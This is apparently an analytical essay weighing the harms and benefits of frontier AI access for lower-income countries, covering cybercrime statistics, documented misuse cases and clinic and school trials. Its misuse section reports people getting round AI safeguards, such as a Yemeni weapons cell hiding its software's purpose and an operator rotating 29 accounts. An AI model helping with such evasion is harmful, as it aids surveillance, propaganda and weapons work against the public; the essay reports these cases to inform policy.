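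For now, attackers must get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring to use these models. That will change when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, which Haigh expects during 2027 based on how far open-weight models currently lag. But the lag might change. AISI cautioned that its measurement of the lag wasn't a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview.

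Whatever its exact length, a delay helps some countries more than others. Haigh advises organisations to install patches within hours, monitor continuously, take offline any internet-facing system they can't patch, and keep tested backups. A company with a security team can do much of this by the end of 2027, but a provincial hospital with one IT technician can't. Unless the hospital gets help, a delay only postpones the attack.

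### A digital bank and a new government

Proponents of caution describe two scenarios that could go wrong, without claiming that either will happen. In the first, a group in a divided region tries to set up a local digital bank. Its enemies get AI hacking tools from the dark web or foreign backers and rob the bank repeatedly, until the founders give up and everyone goes back to cash. Later, a foreign company arrives with a finished banking system protected by AI. The region adopts it, never learns to build its own, and has to hope the company won't use its position for extortion.

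The first half of this is believable, and it points to a harm that the worked example leaves out. If people in B abandon a service because of repeated attacks, the attacks on it stop and recorded losses fall. The country is worse off because loans aren't made and people can't send payments, but no count of cyber losses will include that damage.

The second half of the argument is weaker. Banks everywhere buy software and security from outside companies, and few could write their own. Depending on these companies carries risks, especially if one supplier serves a whole country and answers to a foreign government. But a region with a working foreign-built bank is surely better off than one with no bank, and the argument's proponents concede that buying protection this way might reduce the danger. They object to the loss of sovereignty, which is a reason to want several suppliers and some local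 engineers.

The second scenario is about an unstable country with a history of civil war, where a new government hopes to become democratic. Insurgents use a foreign model to write disinformation in the region's many languages. The government has no contacts at the big technology companies that might slow the spread, and many citizens are new to the internet and have little experience of fake news. The government feels it has no other option, so it puts down the insurgents by force and becomes as brutal as the regime it replaced.

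More has to go wrong in this scenario than in the first. The model has to write convincingly in languages with little training text, the insurgents have to get people to see the material, and enough readers have to believe it and act on it. AI makes the writing easier but helps less with the other steps. Proponents of the argument acknowledge that they know too little about how disinformation affects audiences outside the West or people who are mostly offline.

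The last step is the hardest to accept, because a government that shoots its opponents has chosen to do so. It could instead have gone on the radio, negotiated or enlisted local leaders to answer the rumours. A government could also use the same model to spread its own disinformation, or use the threat of disinformation as an excuse for a crackdown it already wanted. The scenario does include a real disadvantage, which is that a new government in a small market will struggle to get a technology company's attention. A staffed phone line at the company would help with that more than delaying the model's release.

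### Do poorer countries have protections of their own?

One reply to the vulnerability argument is that less digitised economies have less to attack. Neither local nor foreign hackers can shut down a clinic that keeps its records on paper. In the example, B therefore faces 200 attacks while A faces 1,000.

Lower-income countries do have fewer digital systems to attack, but this protects them less every year. ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2026) found the largest gains in connectivity in low- and lower-middle-income economies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, warns that exposure rises when emerging markets take up digital technology faster than they develop the skills, governance and enforcement to go with it. Having fewer systems can also mean having fewer backups. Adrian and colleagues say poorer economies are more exposed to single points of failure, so one successful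 attack may stop a larger share of a country's payments.

Poverty has given some protection, because robbing poor targets didn't pay. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 of skilled labour and succeeds 15% of the time. The criminals need to make about $67,000 from each success to break even. If a model does the work for $168, the median cost in AISI's test, they need about $1,100 at the same success rate. Real attackers have other expenses, such as getting into the network and laundering the money. Even so, a fall this large would make it profitable to attack many small businesses and village savings groups that criminals would once have ignored.

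Another reply is that countries can copy or buy many defences. Most airports adopted similar security procedures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the argument's proponents accept that some protections against AI could spread similarly. They doubt that this would be enough against the worst cyber or biological attacks. But it might help considerably against everyday attacks. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, work as well in poorer countries as in richer ones. A small firm that moves its email to a large cloud provider can rely on the provider's engineers to patch the mail server.

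This reply holds even when the attacker is abroad, because a patch protects a server wherever the attack comes from. But organisations still need money to pay for the subscription, and staff to set up the accounts properly and notice suspicious activity on an employee's login, even at night. Moving to the cloud also makes many organisations depend on the same few companies, which is the concentration that worries the IMF.

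The argument's proponents raise the last objection themselves: a shortage of technical skills may limit local misuse. That may be true for now of a hacker trying to break into a local bank's network. But the Astra models worked out their own route through Zero Energy when AISI gave them only a goal, so the skill an attacker needs is also falling.

More importantly, the reply does not apply when the attacker is abroad. A shortage of programmers in one country does not hold back a gang in another, and it leaves the first country with fewer people who could stop the gang or repair the damage.

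## What harm has been recorded so far?

If capable models do the most damage where defences are weak, some of that damage should have appeared by now. But harm is hard to trace to AI, because police often can't tell whether criminals used it, and AI companies can see what their customers ask for but seldom learn what came of it.

### INTERPOL's figures for Africa

The most widely quoted figure is that AI is linked to 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa. It comes from INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), for which INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries about 2025. Of these, 36 answered, with a response rate of 94% in West Africa but only 56% in East Africa. *AI Fuels 55% of African Cybercrimes as Losses Top $480 Million* (2026), from the investigative journalism network OCCRP, puts the number of respondents at 26, but this is probably a slip, since INTERPOL's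 report and press release both give 36.

INTERPOL reported that 55% of cybercrime cases involved AI, but this is probably a misreading of its own survey. INTERPOL had asked how often police saw AI in cybercrime cases, and 8% of the answers were "frequently" and 47% "occasionally". The other options were "rarely", "never" and "not sure". These answers make sense as descriptions of what a country's police see across many cases, and the percentages match 3 and 17 countries out of 36. So the 55% is most likely the share of countries whose police had seen AI at least occasionally, and the share of cases is unknown. If police in those 20 countries found AI in one case out of ten, and police in the other 16 found none, the true share of cases would be below 10%, but the survey would still produce 55%.

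The wording also got stronger as the figure was repeated. INTERPOL's report described AI as involved "in some capacity", which could include a fraudster using a chatbot to correct his spelling. INTERPOL's press release (2026) said AI was "enabling" 55% of reported cybercrimes, and OCCRP wrote that AI "powers" them.

The police who answered were also poorly placed to judge whether AI was involved. Only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats, and 8% of intelligence analysts had advanced expertise. Most frontline officers had no training in recognising AI-generated material. They could easily fail to recognise that a model had written a polished phishing email, or blame AI for one that a person wrote, so their answers could understate or overstate AI's role.

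The survey's most useful figures may be those on police readiness, because police know more about their own shortages than about criminals' software. Among the agencies surveyed, 94% lacked enough digital forensic tools. Only 17% of countries had a cybercrime unit with more than 100 staff, and many units had fewer than ten. Victims of ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, couldn't get their files back, according to 66% of agencies. That fits the claim that recovery is harder in poorer countries, though INTERPOL gives no comparable figure for rich ones.

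### Did losses really more than double?

INTERPOL also reports that losses to cybercrime rose from $192m in 2024 to $484m in 2025, and attributes the rise mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen credentials and automated deception. The sourcing for these figures is circular. INTERPOL's report credits them to Microsoft, whose *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) credits them to the World Economic Forum. The Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas Impact Report 2025* (2025) credits them back to INTERPOL, as the results of two police operations.

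INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) links cases from Operation Serengeti, which ran in September and October 2024, to nearly $193m in losses worldwide. Infosecurity Magazine's *Interpol-Led African Cybercrime Crackdown Leads to 1209 Arrests* attributes losses of $484,965,199 to the criminals police targeted in Operation Serengeti 2.0, which ran between June and August 2025. Both figures reflect what police uncovered in the crackdowns and are not estimates of what Africa lost in either year.

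A single case accounts for the whole increase. In Zambia, police broke up an investment fraud that had taken about $300m from 65,000 people.

| | Losses | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Serengeti, 2024 | $193m | 35,224 |
| Operation Serengeti 2.0, 2025 | $485m | 87,858 |
| Serengeti 2.0 without the Zambian fraud | about $185m | about 23,000 |

Without Zambia, both the losses and the number of victims would have fallen. Infosecurity Magazine describes fake cryptocurrency advertisements and fraudulent apps but doesn't mention AI, and neither does INTERPOL's brief account of the same fraud. The fraudsters may still have used AI. But the figures don't show that African losses doubled, so they can't show that AI caused them to double.

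Actual losses are surely much larger than $484m. INTERPOL cites estimates of at least $5bn in direct damage across Africa in 2025, and 89% of respondents called underreporting a problem. Without a comparable estimate for 2024, nobody can tell how fast the total grew, let alone how much AI added to it.

Some other details in the report need checking. It gives 120 arrests for Serengeti 2.0, but INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) gives 1,209. It also presents PromptLock, ransomware that uses generative AI to write its own code, as an emerging strain, but a few pages later describes it as an academic concept.

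AI-assisted fraud is nonetheless real. In Uganda, criminals promoted a fake investment scheme with a deepfake video of a prominent public figure, and victims lost more than $2m before the authorities intervened. Promoters of two other fake trading platforms used deepfakes of national leaders. Microsoft describes attackers using AI to tailor phishing messages to local languages and cultures, which used to require help from a fluent speaker.

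But much of the harm INTERPOL describes didn't need AI. Namibia's national telecoms provider exposed 500,000 personal and financial records because it left an administrative page open to the internet. In Kenya, fraudsters took over phone numbers, often by persuading phone company staff to help, and drained an estimated $3.8m from mobile wallets. Deepfakes do use AI, but they come from image, video and voice generators, many of which are small and widely available. Withholding the newest frontier model probably wouldn't have protected the victims in Uganda.

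### The African cases in Anthropic's report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fewer cases in more detail. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is.

The most serious African case is in Mali. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, and can compile a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, and the subscriber designed the platform to bypass this requirement. Claude did work that would normally take a team of engineers. The design work stopped when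 Anthropic banned the subscriber's account, but the platform kept running because a different model, on the intelligence service's own computers, writes the dossiers.

Anthropic cites findings by Human Rights Watch and the US State Department that Malian security services have detained and abducted journalists and opposition figures, but it doesn't connect any particular detention to the platform. There is good evidence that the platform exists, but no public evidence yet of how it has affected people.

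A Russian speaker in Bangui, in the Central African Republic, used Claude to run a daily propaganda operation through a local radio station. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The operator had Claude write pro-Russian and anti-French stories in the style of a local journalist, forge government documents and keep track of opposition politicians. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the operator switched to anonymous sources. Anthropic removed the account after a tip from the same investigators. The station had broadcast for years without Claude and can presumably continue.

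The Kenyan case was much smaller. One person had Claude turn prepared talking points into batches of 50 posts that looked like the views of ordinary citizens. The posts praised the energy minister and claimed that the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. Anthropic found no sign that they reached real people. It banned the account after OpenAI passed on a tip about similar activity on OpenAI's platform.

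In another operation aimed partly at the Democratic Republic of Congo, a French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites. Of at least 8,913 articles, 318 were about Congo, mostly taking the government's side in its conflict with Rwanda. The agency also used Claude to rewrite the same story for opposing audiences in about 20 languages. Anthropic couldn't identify the agency's customers, and banned the agency before its sites had attracted much of an audience.

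Two more cases had African victims or subjects but no known African operator. Hackers whom Anthropic ties to Russian espionage used AI throughout a campaign in which they stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa. An operator whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used the identity of a Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write testimony about the war in Sudan for the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic banned the accounts involved but couldn't confirm that the testimony had reached its intended audience.

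Of these six operations, only the Malian and Kenyan ones appear to have been local. The others came from Russia, France and the United Arab Emirates, although the Russian propagandist was working in Bangui. In Mali the customer was the government, which complicates any plan to let governments consent to access on behalf of their citizens.

### What a hosted model lets the developer see

We know about these cases because Claude is a hosted model. Someone who did the same things with a downloaded open-weight model would leave its developer no record. Police might find traces on a seized computer, and researchers might recognise fake articles once they were online, but nobody would see the work as it happened. Mali's intelligence service now presumably uses an open-weight model to produce its dossiers. The outside world might never have heard of the platform if the consultant had not used Claude.

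A count of known cases will therefore make hosted models look worse than they are compared with open-weight ones. It will also make Anthropic look worse than companies that investigate or publish less. But Anthropic sells safeguards as part of its product and gains from appearing vigilant, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence because it consists of private conversations.

### Armed groups

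The case closest to what proponents of caution fear is that of a weapons cell in northern Yemen. According to Anthropic, its members were working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and another set of missiles. They used Claude instead of human software engineers to write and test guidance software. Safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all, partly because the cell hid the software's purpose. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude why it had.

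Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with outside partners, but the cell had already built simulation tools that work offline. Anthropic didn't name the group. The Houthi movement, which has controlled most of northern Yemen for years, is an obvious candidate, but that's a guess.

This is strong evidence that people building weapons in a low-income country wanted a frontier model and used it for real work, but weak evidence that it made them more dangerous, because they already had hardware and expertise. Anthropic also has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

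The Central African case is also linked to an armed group, through Wagner, but Claude was used there for propaganda. In the Syrian case, an operator working in Chinese, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, used Claude to find and approach people who could inform on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. None of these cases involved insurgents using a model to overthrow a government or attack its infrastructure.

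### Elections

There are more election cases, but there is little evidence that they mattered. In Malaysia, the Istanbul company BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build a system for manipulating voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with about a thousand fake accounts and messages tailored to tensions over race, religion and royalty. In Moldova, a former editor of a Russian state outlet used Claude to produce articles for Russian media, and spread false claims about the president before the parliamentary election of September 2025. The one Moldovan post that Anthropic could match exactly had about 2,000 views.

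A case in Bangladesh partly tests the scenario in which insurgents flood a country with false stories in local languages. One person in a rural district, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, automated the writing of fake Bengali news supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The operator was targeting rural supporters who couldn't read well and wanted stories simple enough that "even village people understand". The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. The model could evidently write usable Bengali, and one person could use it to do the work of a small newsroom.

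Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence that the operator's content spread any further. It rates influence operations on a six-step scale of how far their content spreads. The Bangladeshi operation reached the third step, the Malaysian one the second and the Kenyan one the first. The Central African operation reached the fourth because it had a radio station.

Anthropic's account is good evidence of what these operators made and intended. But Anthropic can't see what voters read, and it presents no evidence that any of the operations changed a vote. Campaigns that a company catches early would probably have low reach, so these cases don't rule out others that worked. However, they suggest that getting people to pay attention is harder than writing the material.

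### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook in Myanmar is the nearest precedent for a product that spread before anyone could moderate it in the local language. When foreign mobile operators arrived in 2014, the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50, and by 2018 roughly 20 million people there used Facebook. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two Burmese speakers were reviewing posts for the company. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh.

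The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet. The mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. Facebook commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which also found that people had used the site to incite offline violence. Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough to prevent this.

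This is the best-known case of its kind, and researchers had good evidence that Facebook had contributed to the violence, but neither investigation could measure how much of it the posts had caused. The UN mission asked for an independent inquiry into that question, and regretted that Facebook couldn't provide figures on hate speech in the country.

The analogy with AI models fails in some important ways. Facebook showed posts to millions of people and promoted the ones that got a reaction, whereas a language model produces text that someone still has to distribute. Facebook also kept control of its service. It could hire more Burmese speakers, and in August 2018 it removed the accounts of the army's commander-in-chief. Among AI developers, only those that host their models have similar control. The army was also among the main culprits, so rules designed to keep a product away from rebels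 and criminals would not have applied to it.

The comparison holds best for safeguards in local languages. Anyone could have predicted Facebook's failure from how few Burmese-speaking moderators it had. Waiting a year would have helped only if the company had spent that year hiring more. Likewise, delaying an AI model whose safeguards are weak in Burmese or Swahili helps only if the developer uses the time to fix them.

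### Catastrophic misuse is still a forecast

There is good evidence that AI has been used for fraud and surveillance in lower-income countries, but there is no reliable total for either. Besides the Malian platform, Anthropic found two units tied to Iran's security forces that used Claude to build surveillance tools, and one claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. There is also good evidence of attempts to use AI to influence elections, but little evidence that they had an effect.

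Neither INTERPOL nor Anthropic reports a mass-casualty attack, or a nationwide failure of essential services, that people in a lower-income country caused with the help of AI. The closest case is the Yemeni missile work, a failed test. Anthropic also describes five cases of worrying biological research, including work on chikungunya and bird flu viruses, but it doesn't name the countries, so these cases aren't evidence for or against the claim about lower-income ones. The people involved were working scientists, most of them with state backing, rather than the terrorists or criminals in fragile states whom the case for caution is about, and Anthropic doesn't accuse them of intending harm.

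That record is only modestly reassuring, because it lags behind the technology. INTERPOL's figures are for 2025. Apart from one case in which someone illicitly used a top model's output to train another, the misuse that Anthropic found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. Anthropic partly credits strong safeguards for the difference, which will matter less once equally capable open-weight models are available.

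## What do people gain from access?

Researchers have measured the benefits of AI in lower-income countries better than the harms, because a clinic or school can give a tool to half its staff or pupils and compare their results with the other half's. AI often improves answers, written records and test scores in these trials. It's much less clear that AI makes patients healthier or firms richer.

### A clinic tool in Nairobi

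Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the officer fills it in, but the officer still makes every decision. Green means no concerns, yellow means a moderate concern, and red means the officer must read a warning before continuing.

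In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits from this rollout. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of a sample of 5,666 visits. After staff had a month to get used to it, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than clinicians without it.

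These are relative reductions. The study's figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and still found one in 49% of visits with it. The results also call for caution because OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and employed several of the authors, and because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

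The gains also took a lot of management. In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%. Clinicians at first left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. That share fell to 20% after Penda made the tool faster, coached staff and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers.

A randomized trial of the same tool began four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, June 2026). They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%)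 and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the odds to a slight increase.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The adjustment accounts for which clinic a patient attended and which officer they saw. This matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at places like Zimmerman do worse whoever treats them, the raw totals make AI look worse than it is. Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss the reversal, but this is the likeliest explanation. An invented example with two clinics shows how it can happen:

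| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 300 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,300 (2.5%) | 27 of 1,300 (2.1%) |

AI does better in each clinic but worse in the total, because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common.

The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it isn't good evidence of a benefit either. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but they were likely to agree anyway because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

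The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. If failures had instead fallen by 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, the rate would have dropped from 2.0% to about 1.75%, and a trial of this size would probably have missed the difference. The two Kenyan studies are therefore compatible. Together they make a large short-term benefit unlikely, but a small one is still quite plausible.

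### Why fewer errors need not mean healthier patients

Most errors that raters mark do no visible harm within two weeks. Raters in the first study found treatment errors in around half of visits, but only about one patient in fifty in the trial had a treatment failure. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is a mistake, for instance, but the cold clears up anyway. Other mistakes, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, take longer than two weeks to cause harm.

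Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases with red warnings and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72%.

Some of the improvement may have been in the officers' notes rather than in their care. Experts who read 2,000 records from the trial were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had AI. But officers with AI were no better at prescribing antibiotics to feverish patients or starting treatment for high blood pressure.

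Two features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Penda's care was already better than that of many Kenyan clinics, which left less to improve. Korom and colleagues had also found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid common mistakes before any warning appeared. If some of them ended up in the trial's control group, those habits would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

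The tool was at least cheap. GPT-4o cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower with AI, though these figures leave out the cost of the electronic records and the coaching.

It also seems fairly safe, but reviewers disagree about how safe. Agweyu and colleagues linked no serious harm in the trial to AI. Penda's own staff audited 100 cases from an earlier version, which clinicians had to switch on themselves, and found no harmful advice. But physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 found harmful advice in 7.8% (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). If that was the true rate, an audit of 100 cases would find none only about once in 3,000 tries, so the reviewers were probably using different standards. Clinicians kept 67 harmful suggestions in their final notes, while the tool helped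 them completely remove a risk from 118 records. That is still a net gain, though smaller than the audit would suggest.

### What doctors on the spot saw in Nigeria

Reading a patient's record is a poor substitute for seeing the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Kano, Nigeria. At two private clinics, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote care plans and then revised them after feedback from GPT-4. A doctor at the clinic separately saw and treated each patient, then rated both plans without knowing which one had been revised.

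The health workers said the tool helped them give better care to 95% of patients, and they changed their prescriptions for 54%. However, the on-site doctors found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary drugs but included more useless tests.

Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 of the patients found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones, whereas the on-site doctors saw no significant improvement for the same patients. Abaluck and colleagues chose these cases because the on-site doctors had rated the original plan as very harmful or the change as large, so the academics' figures don't apply to all 660 patients.

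Laboratory tests provided a third measure of AI's effect. With AI, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests, and almost all the tests they dropped would have come back negative. But they also ordered 27 more anaemia tests, and only one was positive, a lower rate than broad testing of patients with symptoms produced. The health workers got no better at matching patients to the right treatment for malaria, anaemia or urinary infections.

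The doctors' disagreement seems mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics gave AI a lot of credit for prompting treatment, and they may be right, since untreated high blood pressure kills people over many years. The on-site doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that they would keep taking the pills. It would take years of follow-up to find out.

The Kenyan error reductions are also based on physicians' reviews of records, so they may overstate the improvement in care in the same way. Only a study that follows patients can settle this, and for rare outcomes like death or a hospital stay, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that it would need more than 100,000 patients.

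### Better answers in Rwanda and Pakistan

AI does best in studies that judge its answers directly. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and had experts score a sample of answers on a five-point scale. All five models scored higher than local doctors and nurses. In English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, about 0.8 points above the general practitioners. Most of the models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, the national language. A model's answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's.

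The models gave longer, more structured answers, which the experts seemed to prefer, but nobody checked whether the advice helped patients. Still, a village health worker usually can't phone a doctor about every case, so without a model they would often get no answer.

In a trial in Pakistan, 58 doctors who had trained in using AI worked through written cases. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, identifies the model as GPT-4o.

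That is a huge difference, but this kind of result tends to shrink in a real clinic, where a clinician has to get from the patient the relevant facts that a written case already contains. In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the on-site doctor's description of the symptoms instead of the health worker's. This improved its suggestions about tests a little, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

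The Pakistani model on its own scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors who could consult it. Even doctors with training evidently left much of the model's ability unused.

### Schools

The evidence from schools is more encouraging, because the trials measured what pupils learned. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in nine secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Over six weeks in 2024, pupils could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, working in pairs with Microsoft's free Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the opening prompts and kept pupils on task. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The pupils also did better in their ordinary end-of-year exam, which covered much more than the sessions.

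The trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra study time. Pupils in the programme could get up to 18 additional hours of supervised English, and the control group got no equivalent sessions. Perhaps the same amount of time with a good workbook would have helped nearly as much.

A later trial in Sierra Leone, reported in Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), deals with this problem. Teachers in half of 48 mathematics classes used Gemini in about half of their normal lessons for eight weeks, while the others taught as usual. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and the trial added no lessons. Across 1,763 pupils, Gemini raised scores by an estimated 0.258 standard deviations. The 95% interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company wrote and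 ran the exams.

The country, subject and model were all different, which if anything makes the similar result more persuasive. De Simone and colleagues also cite a study in Ghana in which pupils who used an AI maths tutor on a phone for an hour a week gained 0.36 standard deviations.

Both trials report gains equivalent to extra years of schooling, 1.5 to 2 in Nigeria and 1.2 to 1.7 in Sierra Leone. These figures are so large for a few weeks' work mostly because pupils learn little in a normal year. The Sierra Leonean conversion implies that pupils gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in an ordinary year.

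In both countries, pupils who were already doing well gained the most. How pupils use the tool matters too. A Turkish study that De Simone and colleagues cite found that a chatbot could harm learning when pupils relied on it too heavily, and had better effects when it was instructed to act as a tutor.

### Small firms and farms

Advice helps people less when their main problem is something else. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 Kenyan business owners. Some got a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. After several months, the assistant had no average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by roughly 15% to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and those who had been struggling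 did 8% to 10% worse.

The struggling owners asked for help about as often as the others, but they tended to ask about harder problems, where generic advice is less useful and may be expensive to follow. For example, an owner with no savings who spends money on a failed promotion is worse off than one who never tried it.

There is better evidence that farmers use AI than that it helps them. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in four countries. Farmers came back to it and said it was useful, as the health workers in Kano said of their tool. But without a comparison group and measured harvests, we can't tell whether it helped them grow more.

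### Do poorer countries gain less from the same model?

One argument against worrying much about restricted access is that poor countries can't make good use of AI yet. A correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient if the pharmacy has run out of the drug. A good business plan needs credit, and an online tutor needs electricity. Economists call these things complements, because each is worth more when the others are present. If Congo lacks most of AI's complements, it would lose less from restricted access than Germany would.

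The trials partly support this argument. Researchers mostly tested AI where the complements were already in place. Penda's clinics have laboratories, pharmacies and electronic records, and De Simone and colleagues picked schools with computer labs, though these schools still had power cuts and lost their internet connection. Gains could be much smaller in a rural clinic or school. The unequal results for pupils and business owners also suggest that skill and money are complements.

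Supporters of access argue that expertise is one of the things poor countries lack most, so additional expertise is worth more there. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.9. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* tested this argument by giving written cases to 249 doctors in three countries. Access to GPT-4o improved performance by 18% in Kenya, 10.7% in Indonesia and 7.2% in the Netherlands.

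Written cases don't account for drug shortages, though. A rough calculation can include them by assuming that those percentages translate directly into better treatment decisions, and that every Dutch patient gets the treatment the doctor chooses. Kenya then gains more than the Netherlands as long as at least 40% of Kenyan patients can get theirs. This seems likely in Nairobi, but it may not be in a remote district with unreliable drug supplies.

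There is also direct evidence that expertise can help despite the shortages. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomized trial in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved patients' outcomes. Better care could also save many lives. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system.

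The case for access seems stronger in health and teaching than in business. Many clinics have basic drugs but too few people who know when to prescribe them, while a struggling shopkeeper is more likely to be short of customers and cash than of advice. Where people lack the other things they need to act on a model's advice, that is a reason to supply them, since the model often costs less than the rest.

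### Which of these gains need a frontier model?

All these trials used models that are now old and far weaker than today's. The Kenyan, Nigerian and Pakistani trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The newest model in any of the trials was Gemini 3.0 Pro, which pupils in Sierra Leone used for the last three weeks of the 2025 trial. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

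The trials may understate what people could gain from current models. But delaying a new frontier model wouldn't take away most of the measured gains, because models at the level of GPT-4o were enough to produce them. The best open-weight models are months behind the frontier and well ahead of GPT-4o.

Even in early 2025, open-weight models were good enough for some of this work. In Rwanda, one of them, DeepSeek R1, scored 4.16 in English, below Gemini's 4.56 but about 0.4 points above the general practitioners. Meditron-70B, an open model for medicine, also beat the clinicians in English, but its Kinyarwanda output was unusable.

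A better model would probably add less at Penda than one might expect. Korom and colleagues report that a fast answer mattered more than extra reasoning ability, because advice is awkward to act on once the officer has explained the treatment. Officers who dismissed good warnings might also have dismissed them from a more capable model.

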